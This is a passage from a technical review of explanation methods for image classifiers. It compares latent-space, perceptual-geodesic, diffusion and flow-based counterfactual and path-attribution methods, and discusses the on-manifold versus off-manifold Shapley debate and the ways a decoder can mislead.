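Here ℓ is the classifier's loss for the target class, computed on the mean image μ(z), and η is the step size. Multiplying by M⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where the image or σ changes quickly. Since σ rises steeply at the edge of the data, an outward step there is much shorter than a step along the edge. Dividing by the length of r keeps the search from stalling there.

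The variance term J_σᵀJ_σ is essential, as a short calculation shows. Without it, M is just JᵀJ, and a small step changes the image in the direction

−J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is now the gradient with respect to the pixels. The matrix in front of it is the projection onto the tangent space of the decoder's range, which, unlike JJᵀ, does not damp directions with small singular values. In the earlier example with the decoder D(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂) and the pixel gradient (1, 100), an ordinary latent search moves the image along (1, 0.01). The Riemannian search without the variance term moves it along (1, 100), exactly like a search in pixel space. Only the variance term then keeps the code from leaving the region of the training data.

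In return, the direction of each step no longer depends on the arbitrary choice of latent coordinates. Pegios and colleagues also propose a version that measures changes in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of in pixels. They expect this distance to grow near the decision boundary, which should give smoother paths.

None of the experiments uses images. In one, the data form a curved surface in three dimensions with a hole in the middle. An ordinary latent search ran through the hole whether the decoder was a VAE or a normalizing flow, while the Riemannian search avoided it.

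Another experiment uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After 100 steps, the ordinary search had flipped the label in 99 percent of cases and the Riemannian search in 96 percent, but their average distances to the nearest training record were 0.33 and 0.06. Part of this difference arises because the ordinary search had gone further past the decision boundary. Even at similar average confidence, though, the ordinary search was further from the data, at 0.20 after 50 steps (confidence 0.93) compared with 0.05 for the Riemannian search after 150 steps (confidence 0.89). The Riemannian search is slower and had flipped only 70 percent of the labels after 50 steps.

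### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues, who had also developed Manifold Integrated Gradients, introduced Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG) in 2026. PCG explains ordinary image classifiers but measures distance with the features of a separate, robust network, which adversarial training has made less sensitive to small pixel changes. The gradients of such networks tend to follow the data manifold more closely, so Zaher and colleagues expect the networks' features to match human perception better.

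Let hₖ(x) be the activations of the robust network's layer k for the image x, and let Nₖ be the number of these activations. The latent metric is

G(z) = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) · JₖᵀJₖ,

where Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of hₖ(D(z)) with respect to z. Dividing by Nₖ prevents large layers from dominating. Zaher and colleagues use five layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

As with other geodesics, there is no need to compute the matrices. A chain of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T has the energy

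E = (T/2) · Σᵢ Σₖ (1/Nₖ) · ‖hₖ(D(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(D(zᵢ))‖².

This is the energy that Shao and colleagues minimised, with robust features in place of pixels. To turn a cat into a dog, the method works in two phases:

1. Encode the photograph of the cat and any real photograph of a dog, and place the other codes at equal intervals on the line between them.
2. In phase 1, keep both ends fixed and move the codes in between for 200 steps to reduce E.
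3. In phase 2, release the dog end and minimise E + λℓ for 300 steps, where ℓ is the classifier's loss for "dog" at that end. E pulls the end towards the cat, while ℓ keeps it on the dog side. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and increases fivefold every 50 steps.
4. Every 50 steps during phase 2, re-anchor the path. Find the point closest to the cat that the classifier already labels as a dog, make it the new end, and discard everything beyond it. Then add midpoints to restore the original number of codes.

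The final endpoint is the counterfactual. The chain is also a decoded path from the cat to that image, so it could be used for path attribution, although Zaher and colleagues do not use it that way. Neighbouring images on these paths had an average LPIPS distance of 0.07, compared with 0.51 on straight latent lines between the same endpoints. The endpoints were only about 0.24 apart, so the straight lines seem to have passed through quite different images.

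#### Results on animal photographs

Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on images of animals (the AFHQ data set), faces and plant leaves. On AFHQ, they compared it with REVISE, Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals and both versions of the Riemannian search. All the methods used the same StyleGAN2 generator.

Two of their measures use robust networks. Robust FID is the usual FID computed with a robustly trained network, and here it compares the counterfactuals with real images of the target class. The semantic margin of a counterfactual is

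(mean distance to the 16 nearest training images of other classes) − (mean distance to the 16 nearest of the target class),

measured in robust features. It is positive if the counterfactual lies closer to the target class.

| Method | Labels flipped | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS from original | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
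| Riemannian search, pixels | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian search, classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

All five methods nearly always flipped the label, so the flip rate hardly distinguishes them. PCG did best on every other measure in the table. In the published examples, the animals' ears, muzzles and fur change, while pose and lighting stay the same.

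Zaher and colleagues describe many of the other methods' results as adversarial examples, but the high LPIPS values for REVISE and Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals do not suggest nearly invisible changes. Based on other figures in the paper, two random dog photographs have an average LPIPS distance of at most about 0.8. The REVISE results, at 0.85, were therefore about as far from their originals as two random dog photographs are from each other. This looks more like visible distortion, or a search that strayed too far, than a classic adversarial example.

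#### Are the measures independent of the method?

PCG minimises changes in a robust network's features, and several of the tests measure changes in robust features. To keep evaluation separate from optimisation, Zaher and colleagues used a different network, a robust Inception-V3, to compute the semantic margin and a robust distance between each counterfactual and its original. However, two networks trained to resist similar attacks may still have much in common.

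The distances on AFHQ suggest that using a test that resembles what PCG optimises affects the size of its advantage but not the ranking. In the features of an ordinary VGG-16 network, PCG's counterfactuals were 0.53 from their originals, compared with 0.65 for the next best method. In the features of the robust Inception-V3, the distances were 0.31 and 1.75, so PCG's lead grew from 18 to 82 percent. REVISE was closest in Euclidean pixel distance, at 0.73 compared with 1.14 for PCG, as expected from a method that penalises pixel changes. PCG also did better on the standard FID, but by a smaller margin than on the robust FID.

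The Riemannian baselines may be weaker than the original method. Zaher and colleagues rebuilt them, stating that the code was not public, although Pegios and colleagues give an address for their code. Zaher and colleagues' GAN gives no standard deviation for each pixel, so the rebuilt versions lack the variance term that keeps the original search near the data. The comparison therefore does not show how well the original method would work on photographs.

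#### Where does the realism come from?

Under Zaher and colleagues' metric, a change that fools the classifier but hardly affects the robust network covers almost no distance, because every hₖ stays almost the same. This contradicts their statement that the metric assigns large distances to adversarial directions. It is also the situation in Freiesleben's objection, since a generator that can produce such a change can flip the label with a very short path.

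PCG may avoid these changes mainly because of where it starts. The other methods start at the cat, whereas PCG's end point starts as the decoded copy of a real dog and approaches the decision boundary from the dog side. Even before phase 1, this end point should have a good robust FID and a positive semantic margin, since it is nearly a real dog. Zaher and colleagues do not report the scores of these starting images, and they did not give the other methods the same start, so the table cannot separate the effect of the metric from the effect of starting from a real dog.

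The starting point also affects what the counterfactual can explain. The classifier is not used in phase 1, and in phase 2 it affects only the loss at the end point and the choice of the new end when the path is re-anchored. The result shows roughly where a natural-looking route from cat to dog crosses the decision boundary, but the features that change along this route need not be the ones the classifier uses. In the digit example, a route from a five to a six of the same thickness would change the shape without showing that the classifier is more sensitive to thickness. A more direct test would be to explain a classifier known to rely on a particular cue and check whether PCG changes that cue.

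One of the measures, COUT, involves the classifier itself. It divides the rise in the target class's logit by the size of the change in the classifier's last hidden layer. PCG scored 0.43, and the best of the other methods scored 0.25. PCG thus raises the logit more for a given change in that layer, but COUT does not identify the visible features responsible.

#### Replies and ablations

Zaher and colleagues argue that a search from a single image follows local gradients and gets stuck in adversarial regions, whereas a path between two real images can guide it around them. To test whether the choice of target image matters, they ran PCG 15 times per input with different target images. For cats turned into dogs, the average LPIPS distance between the resulting counterfactuals was only 21 percent of that between random dogs, so the particular dog has little influence. For two face attributes,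 the figures were 22 and 31 percent. However, every run started from a real image of the target class, so the test does not show how well PCG would work without one.

A second experiment provides better evidence that robust features help by themselves. Zaher and colleagues ran the search of Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, which starts from the input alone, on an ordinary classifier and on a robust one. Robust FID fell from 39.7 with the ordinary classifier to 16.6 with the robust one, compared with 9.4 for PCG on an ordinary classifier. Robust gradients therefore produced most of the improvement, even though the search did not start from a real dog. But these gradients came from the classifier being explained, so the two runs explain different classifiers, whereas PCG uses robustness only to measure distance.

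The weight λ controls how far the counterfactual moves from the original. When λ stayed at 0.0001, E dominated and only 37 percent of the end points kept the target label. With the usual increasing schedule, 95 percent did, and the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.21. Starting the schedule at 0.01 raised the share to 97 percent but also increased the distance to 0.51. The claim that PCG finds minimal changes therefore depends on the schedule for λ.

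PCG also worked with a robust vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, and combining early and late layers gave better results than using either group alone. In that experiment, the default version had a semantic margin of 0.42, compared with 0.74 in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference, but even the lower figure is well above those of the other methods.

#### Scope and cost

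Zaher and colleagues limit their claims to latent searches with a fixed generator and an ordinary image classifier. They caution that the distance is most reliable when the robust network and the generator were trained on similar images. An unusual type of image may therefore need its own robust network, which can take a lot of computation to train.

On one H100 graphics card, PCG took 3.4 minutes for an image of 512 by 512 pixels with a path of length T = 10. A latent search with plain gradients took 1.6 minutes, and the rebuilt Riemannian search took 5.7 minutes because it has to solve a system of equations for r at every step. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, PCG took 7.8 minutes.

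Training the generator takes far more compute. The StyleGAN2 models for animals and leaves each took about 140 hours of H100 time, while pretrained models were available for faces. Every latent method in the comparison needs such a generator, so training one is easiest to justify for explaining several classifiers trained on the same kind of image.

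## Diffusion and flow models as the source of the path (from 2022)

The decoders in the previous sections turn a code into an image in one pass, so building a path requires choosing a route through latent space. Diffusion and flow-matching models generate each image in many small steps, which already form a path from random noise to the image, but most of the images along it are visibly noisy.

### From noise to an image in small steps

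A diffusion model uses a network trained to predict the noise that developers have added to photographs. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Coarse features appear before fine details. Wang and Vastola (2025) explain this order in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* by showing that a simple linear term dominates the network's output. They could therefore replace the first 20 to 30 percent of the steps with a formula without losing quality.

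A flow-matching model learns a velocity v(x, t), which specifies how each pixel of the image x should change at time t. At t = 0 the image is noise and at t = 1 it is finished, so generating an image means following the equation dx/dt = v(x, t) from 0 to 1. Training uses pairs of a noise image x₀ and a photograph x₁. The network sees the mixture

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

and learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. Each training pair therefore defines a straight line. The generated paths usually bend, because many of these lines cross and the network learns their average direction at each point.

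Suppose that images have one pixel, which is −1 or 1 equally often. A noise value of 0.5 could be on a line to either value. The average of the two changes, −1.5 and 0.5, is −0.5, so the pixel starts by moving down towards 0. Later it turns round and ends at 1. "Reflow", a second round of training, removes this detour by training a new model on pairs of each noise value and the image that the first model made from it. Here 0.5 is paired with 1, so the pixel moves straight up.

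The decoder is meant to make every image on a decoded latent path realistic, but the state halfway through a flow is about half noise. An ordinary classifier has had little or no training on such states, although they are normal for the flow model.

The model can also estimate the finished image from any state:

x̂ = x_t + (1 − t)·v(x_t, t).

Early estimates are blurry because they average over every image the noise could still become. In the one-pixel example, the estimate at the start is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, halfway between the two possible images. Several of the counterfactual methods below give the classifier the estimate instead of the noisy state.

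### Denoising Diffusion Path

In *Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024), Lei, Li and colleagues introduced DDPath, which uses a diffusion model for path attribution. They argue that earlier methods looked for routes around noisy gradients but overlooked that the images along those routes often differ from the training data. DDPath builds its path from short straight segments. The images along it come from Gaussian distributions centred on the image to be explained, and their noise gradually decreases. The method can be combined with existing ones such as Integrated Gradients (IG), and they report clearer maps and better scores than with traditional path methods.

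Their results do not show that realism caused the improvement, because heavily noised photographs, like dimmed ones, are unlike most classifiers' training data.

### Transport-geodesic attribution

Zhang and colleagues treat choosing a path and sharing credit along it as separate problems. They use a flow model to choose the path and rely on the uniqueness theorem from the background section to decide how to share the credit.

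#### Why a fixed path leaves one rule

For a path γ, let

hᵢ(t) = (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · dγᵢ/dt

be the rate at which pixel i adds to the score at time t. Besides completeness, the proof uses the condition that the credit of pixel i depends on f only through hᵢ, and a further one that a pixel whose hᵢ is always zero gets no credit. The theorem also assumes that for any f and any pixel i there is another score function g for which pixel i has the same hᵢ and every other pixel has a rate of zero. The proof then takes three steps:

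1. Under g, every pixel except i gets no credit.
2. Pixel i must therefore get the whole change in g, which equals ∫₀¹ hᵢ dt by the chain rule.
3. Pixel i has the same hᵢ under f, so it must get the same credit there.

The result is the usual path integral. The argument does not require linearity in f or invariance to speed. Those two conditions and completeness would not be enough, because dividing the change in score equally among all pixels satisfies all three but gives credit to pixels that do not affect the classifier's output.

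The function g may not exist if the path passes through the same image twice, because a smooth function has only one gradient at each image. The integral still works on such a path, but the theorem no longer proves that the integral is the only rule.

#### Choosing the path by least action

To choose the path, Zhang and colleagues consider all flows that turn a distribution of noise images into the distribution of real images. They select the flow with the least "kinetic action", which is the average squared speed of the images, added up over time:

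Action = ∫₀¹ E‖v(x_t, t)‖² dt.

This is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. Between two fixed endpoints, the action is lowest when the image moves in a straight line at constant speed. The remaining choice is which noise image to pair with which photograph. If two one-pixel noise images have the values 0 and 1 and two photographs have the values 2 and 3, the squared distances for the pairs 0→2 and 1→3 add up to 4 + 4 = 8. For the pairs 0→3 and 1→2, they add up to 9 + 1 = 10, so the first pairing is optimal.

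The ideal version of the method is therefore IG with a separate baseline for each input, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The "geodesic" in the method's name refers to a shortest path between two distributions, unlike the geodesic in Manifold IG, which is a curve through the decoder's range.

This choice of path doesn't depend on the classifier, so the gradients the method is meant to explain don't also determine the path. It does depend on squared pixel distance, which is a poor guide to how similar two images look. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that least action is always the best principle, and note that other measures may suit other purposes.

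#### The algorithm

Nobody can compute the ideal flow for photographs, so the method approximates it with a trained flow model:

1. Start from the photograph x and run the flow backwards to obtain a noise image x̂₀, which becomes the baseline.
2. Run the flow forwards from x̂₀ and store the images along the way.
3. Replace the last stored image with x, to remove any numerical error at the end.
4. Add up gradient times pixel change along the stored images.

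The attributions missed the true difference in score by an average of 5.3 percent with 50 steps and 1.3 percent with 200 steps. The path ends at the real photograph, so there is no reconstruction gap.

The baseline looks like static, but the flow can turn it back into the photograph, so it still contains the photograph's information in scrambled form. It counts as an "absence" for the attribution because the classifier cannot extract this information.

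#### Stability across training runs

Two equally good flow models can give different paths and therefore different maps. Zhang and colleagues trained flows with three random seeds and compared the resulting maps using a structural similarity index (1 for identical maps). The average similarity rose from 0.716 after the first round of training to 0.911 after one round of reflow, and the correlation between pixel rankings rose from 0.66 to 0.88.

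It is less clear why reflow helped so much. The action fell by only about 5 percent, from 3,179 to 3,007, which is less than the standard deviation Zhang and colleagues report for either model. In a ten-dimensional test with Gaussian distributions, where the ideal flow is known, reflow cut the excess action from 22 percent to 0.2 percent. The same check isn't possible for images because their ideal flow is unknown. Reflow does not in general find the optimal pairing, and a stable map can also make the same error every time.

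Zhang and colleagues prove that if the learned velocity is within ε of the ideal one, each pixel's attribution is off by at most Cε. But C contains the factor e^L, where L measures how sharply the velocity can vary from one image to the next. For L = 10 this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. The proof also requires the classifier's gradient to change smoothly, which isn't true of standard networks such as the ResNet-18 in the experiments.

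#### The same-endpoint control

Most comparisons between path methods change both the baseline and the path. Zhang and colleagues kept the baseline fixed and changed only the path, using a subset of CIFAR-10. They took the baseline x̂₀ from the flow and connected it to the photograph first along the flow's own path and then along a straight line through pixel space.

| Method | Deletion, black fill (lower is better) | Deletion, blurred fill (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
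|---|---|---|---|
| IG, usual baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Flow baseline, flow path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Flow baseline, straight line | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

With the same endpoints, the straight line did slightly better on both deletion tests and the flow path did slightly better on insertion. Changing only the baseline improved all three scores. On deletion with a blurred fill, for instance, changing the baseline lowered IG's score by 0.086, and then switching from the straight line to the flow path raised it by 0.012. This suggests a large part of the benefit credited to new paths may come from their baselines.

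However, the two paths in this test were probably very similar. In Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment, the flow's path was only 2.3 percent longer than the straight line between its ends, so it could stray from that line by at most about 11 percent of the line's length. Decoded latent paths can bend far more. The images on both paths were also noisy, so the test didn't compare realistic images with unrealistic ones. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their path stays on the data manifold.

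Perez and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to that question. In it, the decoded line consistently beat the straight one only on faces. Together, the two studies are consistent with the view that the path matters mainly when the straight and curved lines would pass through very different images. But the control used one classifier and one generator on small images, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for it. The control also relies on deletion and insertion, which use off-manifold test images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, propose filling the gaps in such images with a diffusion model.

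Zhang and colleagues also tested a path from a diffusion model, without the least-action principle. When they replaced deleted pixels with zeros, the diffusion path scored 0.444 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.456 for the transport flow and 0.670 for IG. On a set of portraits, the scores were 0.175, 0.184 and 0.188, respectively. Least action therefore showed no clear advantage over an ordinary generative path on this test.

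In Diffusion Integrated Gradients, Kim, Lee and Choi (2026) instead train a diffusion model to generate whole attribution paths. The model learns from random paths made by a "stick-breaking" process, which splits a length into random pieces, and the user can then steer it towards paths with preferred properties. Kim et al. report that the method matches or outperforms existing path methods.

### Counterfactuals from partly noised photographs

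If the baseline matters more than the path, a generative model may be most useful for producing the baseline. A counterfactual can serve as the baseline, and diffusion models have become a common way to make counterfactuals. The usual method adds enough noise to a photograph to hide its details but not its layout. The model then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class.

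An ordinary classifier gives poor gradients on noisy images. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2022, avoids this by fully denoising a copy of the image at every step and taking the gradient there. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) notes that DiME's computation grows with the square of the number of steps. A later version, FastDiME, is about 20 times faster because it replaces the full denoising with the one-step estimate x̂. ACE (2023) instead makes an adversarial example first and then denoises it with the diffusion model, which turns a faint perturbation into a visible change.

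Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (LDCE), proposed by Schrodi and colleagues in 2023, reduces the computation by running the diffusion in the compact latent space of a VAE. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes LDCE's other main idea, "consensus guidance". A diffusion model that can generate specific classes implicitly estimates which changes would make an image look more like the target. LDCE compares these changes with the classifier's gradient patch by patch and filters the gradient according to how well the two agree. This should remove adversarial changes, but it could also remove a real cue that only the classifier uses.

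In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, LDCE turned horses into zebras, or zebras into horses, in 81 to 88 percent of images. Its FID was 82 to 84, compared with 24.3 for their own method.

### LeapFactual

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, use a flow without the classifier's gradient. They train it to turn Gaussian noise into the VAE codes of images, and tell it which label the classifier gave to each image. A counterfactual takes two moves:

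1. "Lifting" runs the flow backwards from the image's code to noise, using the original label.
2. "Landing" runs it forwards again, using the target label.

The label is supplied separately, so the noise doesn't need to store it. Cao and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, lifting removes exactly the information in the label and keeps the rest, such as handwriting style.

For example, suppose that along a single latent coordinate, the codes of fours follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the codes of nines follow one with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A four with code 2.5 is one standard deviation above the mean for fours. Lifting takes it to 1, and landing takes it to 6, which is one standard deviation above the mean for nines, so the digit keeps its position relative to its class.

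The method needs only labels, so it also works when the classifier is a human. However, the flow has no information about why the classifier chose a label. If smiling people in the training data wear make-up more often, changing an image's label to "smiling" may add make-up even if the classifier ignores make-up.

Cao and colleagues argue that searches that stop just past the classifier's boundary give uninformative images, such as a "6" without the features of a real six. They want counterfactuals that also actually belong to the target class, and found that adding such images to the training data can improve the classifier. But an image that only the classifier takes for a six reveals a mistake, as the eight without its tail did, and a convincing six would not reveal it.

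Sevellec and colleagues compared LeapFactual with two other methods on handwritten digits. LeapFactual's counterfactuals stayed closest to the original class but resembled the target class least. It also needed by far the least computation, at 0.86 million arithmetic operations per image compared with 175 million for CounterFlow.

### CLEAR and the conflict between classifier and flow

CLEAR, from October 2026, combines a latent flow with the classifier's gradient. It mixes 60 percent of the photograph's code with 40 percent noise, then follows the flow to t = 1 in 20 steps. At each step it decodes the estimate of the finished image, computes the classifier's loss on it, and finds the latent direction u that lowers this loss fastest. It adds u to the flow's velocity v, which changes where the path ends.

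Zeng and colleagues measured how often the two directions conflict, meaning that u · v is negative. The velocity points from the current state to the model's estimate of the clean image, so a conflicting push partly undoes the denoising. CLEAR splits u into a part u∥ along the velocity and a part u⊥ perpendicular to it, and in a conflict uses

û = u⊥ + (1 − β)u∥, with β = −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to at most 1.

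For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.3, 0.95), the cosine between them is −0.3 and β is 0.6. The part of u that opposes v shrinks from −0.3 to −0.12, and the perpendicular part stays at 0.95. CLEAR also limits the length of the push so that it can't overwhelm the flow.

Conflicts were frequent in all five tasks and became more frequent towards the end. The increase surprised Zeng and colleagues, who had expected the two directions to agree more as features of the target class appeared. The strength of the conflict was high early on and then fell quickly for ImageNet changes such as horse to zebra, but peaked midway for smiles and age. On average, CLEAR kept 83 to 89 percent of the opposing part. By the formula for β, this corresponds to an angle of about 93 to 95 degrees between push and velocity, so in most conflicts the two directions were only slightly opposed.

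For smiles, keeping the whole opposing part gave an FID of 4.47 and flipped 99.7 percent of labels. Removing it completely gave an FID of 3.66 and flipped 95.6 percent, while CLEAR's partial reduction gave an FID of 2.18 and flipped 99.6 percent. The opposing part thus seems to contain some useful information about the target class.

This adjustment is much narrower than the tangent projection discussed earlier. The latent space has thousands of dimensions and the velocity is only one direction in it, so û can still contain other changes that lead to unrealistic images. CLEAR limits these changes by using Grad-CAM to find the region that matters most for the target class, applying the push only there, and copying all other pixels from the photograph. When the classifier received the whole decoded image instead of a version with the original pixels outside this region, FID rose to 9.74, a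 larger effect than either change to the conflict rule.

Copying pixels removes the VAE's reconstruction error outside the region, but it also makes a low FID easier to achieve, since most of the pixels then come from a real photograph. CLEAR also keeps only the largest connected region, so it may miss a cue elsewhere in the image.

The table shows how CLEAR compared with other methods in Zeng and colleagues' tests. MaskDiME is a faster variant of DiME that also restricts changes to a region, and RCSB is another region-based method that works on pixels.

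| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: labels flipped | Horse/zebra: FID | Horse/zebra: labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 97.0% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| LDCE, text version | 13.6 | not reported | 82.4 | 81.0% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

CLEAR was best for smiles, but RCSB had a much lower FID for horses and zebras. CLEAR's main advantage is speed. It ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME.

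### CounterFlow

CounterFlow, also from October 2026, removes the noise stage. Sevellec and colleagues train a flow in pixel space that leads directly from an image of one class to an image of another. The velocity v(x, t, y₀, y₁) depends on both the original class y₀ and the target class y₁, so one model covers every pair of classes. Each training image is paired with the most similar image of the target class in its batch, measured by a VAE's codes. An extra loss term rewards changes that move the classifier's prediction towards the target label.

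On CIFAR-10, CounterFlow reached the target label for every image, with an FID of 62.5 relative to the target class. C3LT, an older GAN-based method, reached it for 99 percent of images with an FID of 115.0 and needed about twice as much computation. FastDiME reached it for only 16 percent. On handwritten digits, CounterFlow succeeded for 99.6 percent of images. The FID for the digits used features from the classifier being explained, and CounterFlow was trained to produce images that this classifier assigns to the target label, so that FID is not an independent test of realism.

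Pairing similar images made a modest difference. On CIFAR-10, the FID relative to the original class was 117.0 with similar pairs and 125.1 with random pairs, so the counterfactuals kept less of the original when pairs were random. The tests used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Each new classifier also needs a newly trained flow.

CounterFlow's path runs from one image to another, as path attribution requires. But the flow is trained on mixtures (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ of two real images, the same overlaid images that Integrated Gradients passes through. The training doesn't directly require the images along the path to be realistic, although in the published examples they look fairly similar to the images at both ends.

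In most of these examples, the classifier's label flips early on the path. Sevellec and colleagues conclude that the remaining steps mainly make the new class look plausible. Much of the visible difference between the photograph and the final counterfactual is not needed to change the label. Attribution along the whole path could show this, because changes that leave the score constant add nothing to the total.

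## What is gained and lost against pixel-space explanations (tests and disputes from 2020)

Evaluating the classifier along a path through pixel space means testing it on images unlike its training data, which a decoded path mostly avoids. Whether this makes the decoded path better depends on what the explanation is for. In 2020 researchers debated the same issue for Shapley values, a family of attribution scores closely related to paths.

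### True to the model or true to the data?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the input features, such as pixels. Features are added one at a time, and each feature's score is the change in the model's output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

The features that have not yet joined also need values, and Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compare two ways to choose them. If S is the set of features that have joined, the output for S is either

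v_off(S) = the average of f(x_S, x′_rest) over random data points x′, or

v_on(S) = the average of f(x′) over the data points x′ that agree with x on S.

The off-manifold version splices two data points together, so pixels from one handwritten digit fill the gaps in another. If a fixed baseline image replaces the randomly drawn data point x′, the scores are path attributions averaged over every path that switches pixels one at a time from the baseline to the input. The on-manifold version uses only realistic data points. For images, it needs a learned model of the data because two photographs rarely match on many pixels.

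Suppose that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and that both average zero. For the input (1, 1), the off-manifold scores are 1 and 0, because f ignores x₂. The on-manifold scores are ½ and ½, because either feature alone is enough to predict the output.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call off-manifold scores "true to the model" and on-manifold scores "true to the data", and argue that each has its uses. For example, an applicant refused a loan wants to know what to change to get a different decision from the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the off-manifold ranking. The on-manifold ranking gave credit to features the model did not use,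 and changing those had no effect.

Their other example used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The on-manifold scores found more of the 40. The model tended to use one gene from each group of correlated genes, whereas a biologist would want to test the whole group. But a different kind of model, which spreads its weight over correlated genes, gave similar results with off-manifold scores. That model took seconds to train, compared with six hours for part of the on-manifold calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is the better choice for most explanations of AI systems.

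Frye and colleagues reply that off-manifold scores are often an unreliable guide even to the model, because its behaviour on spliced inputs is uncontrolled. They generated data with 20 features that normally all followed one hidden value. In the outliers, which made up 1 percent of the data, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model detected every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. The off-manifold explanation failed for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The on-manifold explanation failed far less often. Splicing breaks the correlations between features, so the off-manifold calculation itself created outliers.

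They also trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it so that changing the recorded sex alone had little effect. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of people. The fine-tuned network's off-manifold score for sex was zero, although its on-manifold score hardly changed. The zero correctly shows that the network no longer uses the recorded sex, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still differ between men and women.

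The best argument for pixel-space explanations is that correlations in the data can hide what a classifier uses. Suppose that every training X-ray with a collapsed lung also shows a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier that relies on the tube and one that relies on the lung would classify all these images the same way. Erasing the tube from an image would distinguish them, although the training data contain no such image. The difference would matter in a hospital, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted a tube. Pixel-space methods can run such tests without a second model, and they can also reveal sensitivity to faint noise that an attacker could exploit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value as controversial.

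Decoded paths combine features of explanations that are true to the data and those that are true to the model. They evaluate the classifier only on decoded images, but the gradient for a pixel measures the effect of changing that pixel alone, which usually moves the image off the manifold. A pixel that the classifier ignores therefore gets a score of zero, as it must in an explanation that is true to the model. But two classifiers that agree on every realistic image can still get different maps, as in the circle example. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space removes that difference and makes the map true to the data, but it also gives credit to unused pixels.

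### Three ways a decoder can mislead

The most basic problem is that if the decoder cannot render a feature the classifier relies on, such as a fine texture or a small mark, the explanation will leave it out.

Comparing the score f on an image and on its decoded copy shows how much of the score the decoded path leaves unexplained. Suppose f is 0.95 on the image, 0.80 on its decoded copy and 0.05 on the baseline, which is itself a decoded image. The total difference is 0.90, but the decoded path explains only 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The remaining 0.15, a sixth of the total, comes from the difference between the copy and the real image. An explanation should report this share, since the map would otherwise appear to account for the whole score.

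Passing the check does not prove that the decoder has kept everything the classifier uses. It may have removed one mark that raised the score by 0.10 and another that lowered it by 0.10, which would leave the score unchanged. Looking at the difference between the image and its copy can help find such cases.

Reconstructing an image with an autoencoder can substantially change a classifier's prediction. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) compared three classifiers' predictions on original and reconstructed chest X-rays, using 500 images for each combination of classifier, disease and label. The predicted probability fell by 0.12 on average for images with the disease and by 0.04 for images without it. In the worst case, one classifier's average prediction for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32.

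Medical devices also easily disappear from generated counterfactuals. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) checked whether devices visible in an X-ray were still detectable in the counterfactuals from their GAN. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, 40 percent of pacemakers and 32 percent of other hardware remained detectable. A loss designed to preserve such objects raised these figures to 52 and 63 percent, respectively. The numbers are approximate because the detector was only 80 percent accurate. The researchers warn that a missing device could make the counterfactual look like an X-ray of a different patient.

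A decoder may also change correlated attributes together. Suppose one latent coordinate makes the heart larger and the whole X-ray brighter, and the classifier responds only to the heart. A latent search that uses this coordinate changes both, and a viewer cannot tell from the images which change mattered. Path attribution helps somewhat, because the gradient is zero for any pixel the classifier ignores, but it cannot help when the two attributes affect the same pixels.

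Finally, users may mistake the decoder's errors for the classifier's. For example, they could take a badly drawn rib in a counterfactual for a feature the classifier uses. A generator that produces unusually clear cases, as medXGAN seems to have done, can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is on real scans.

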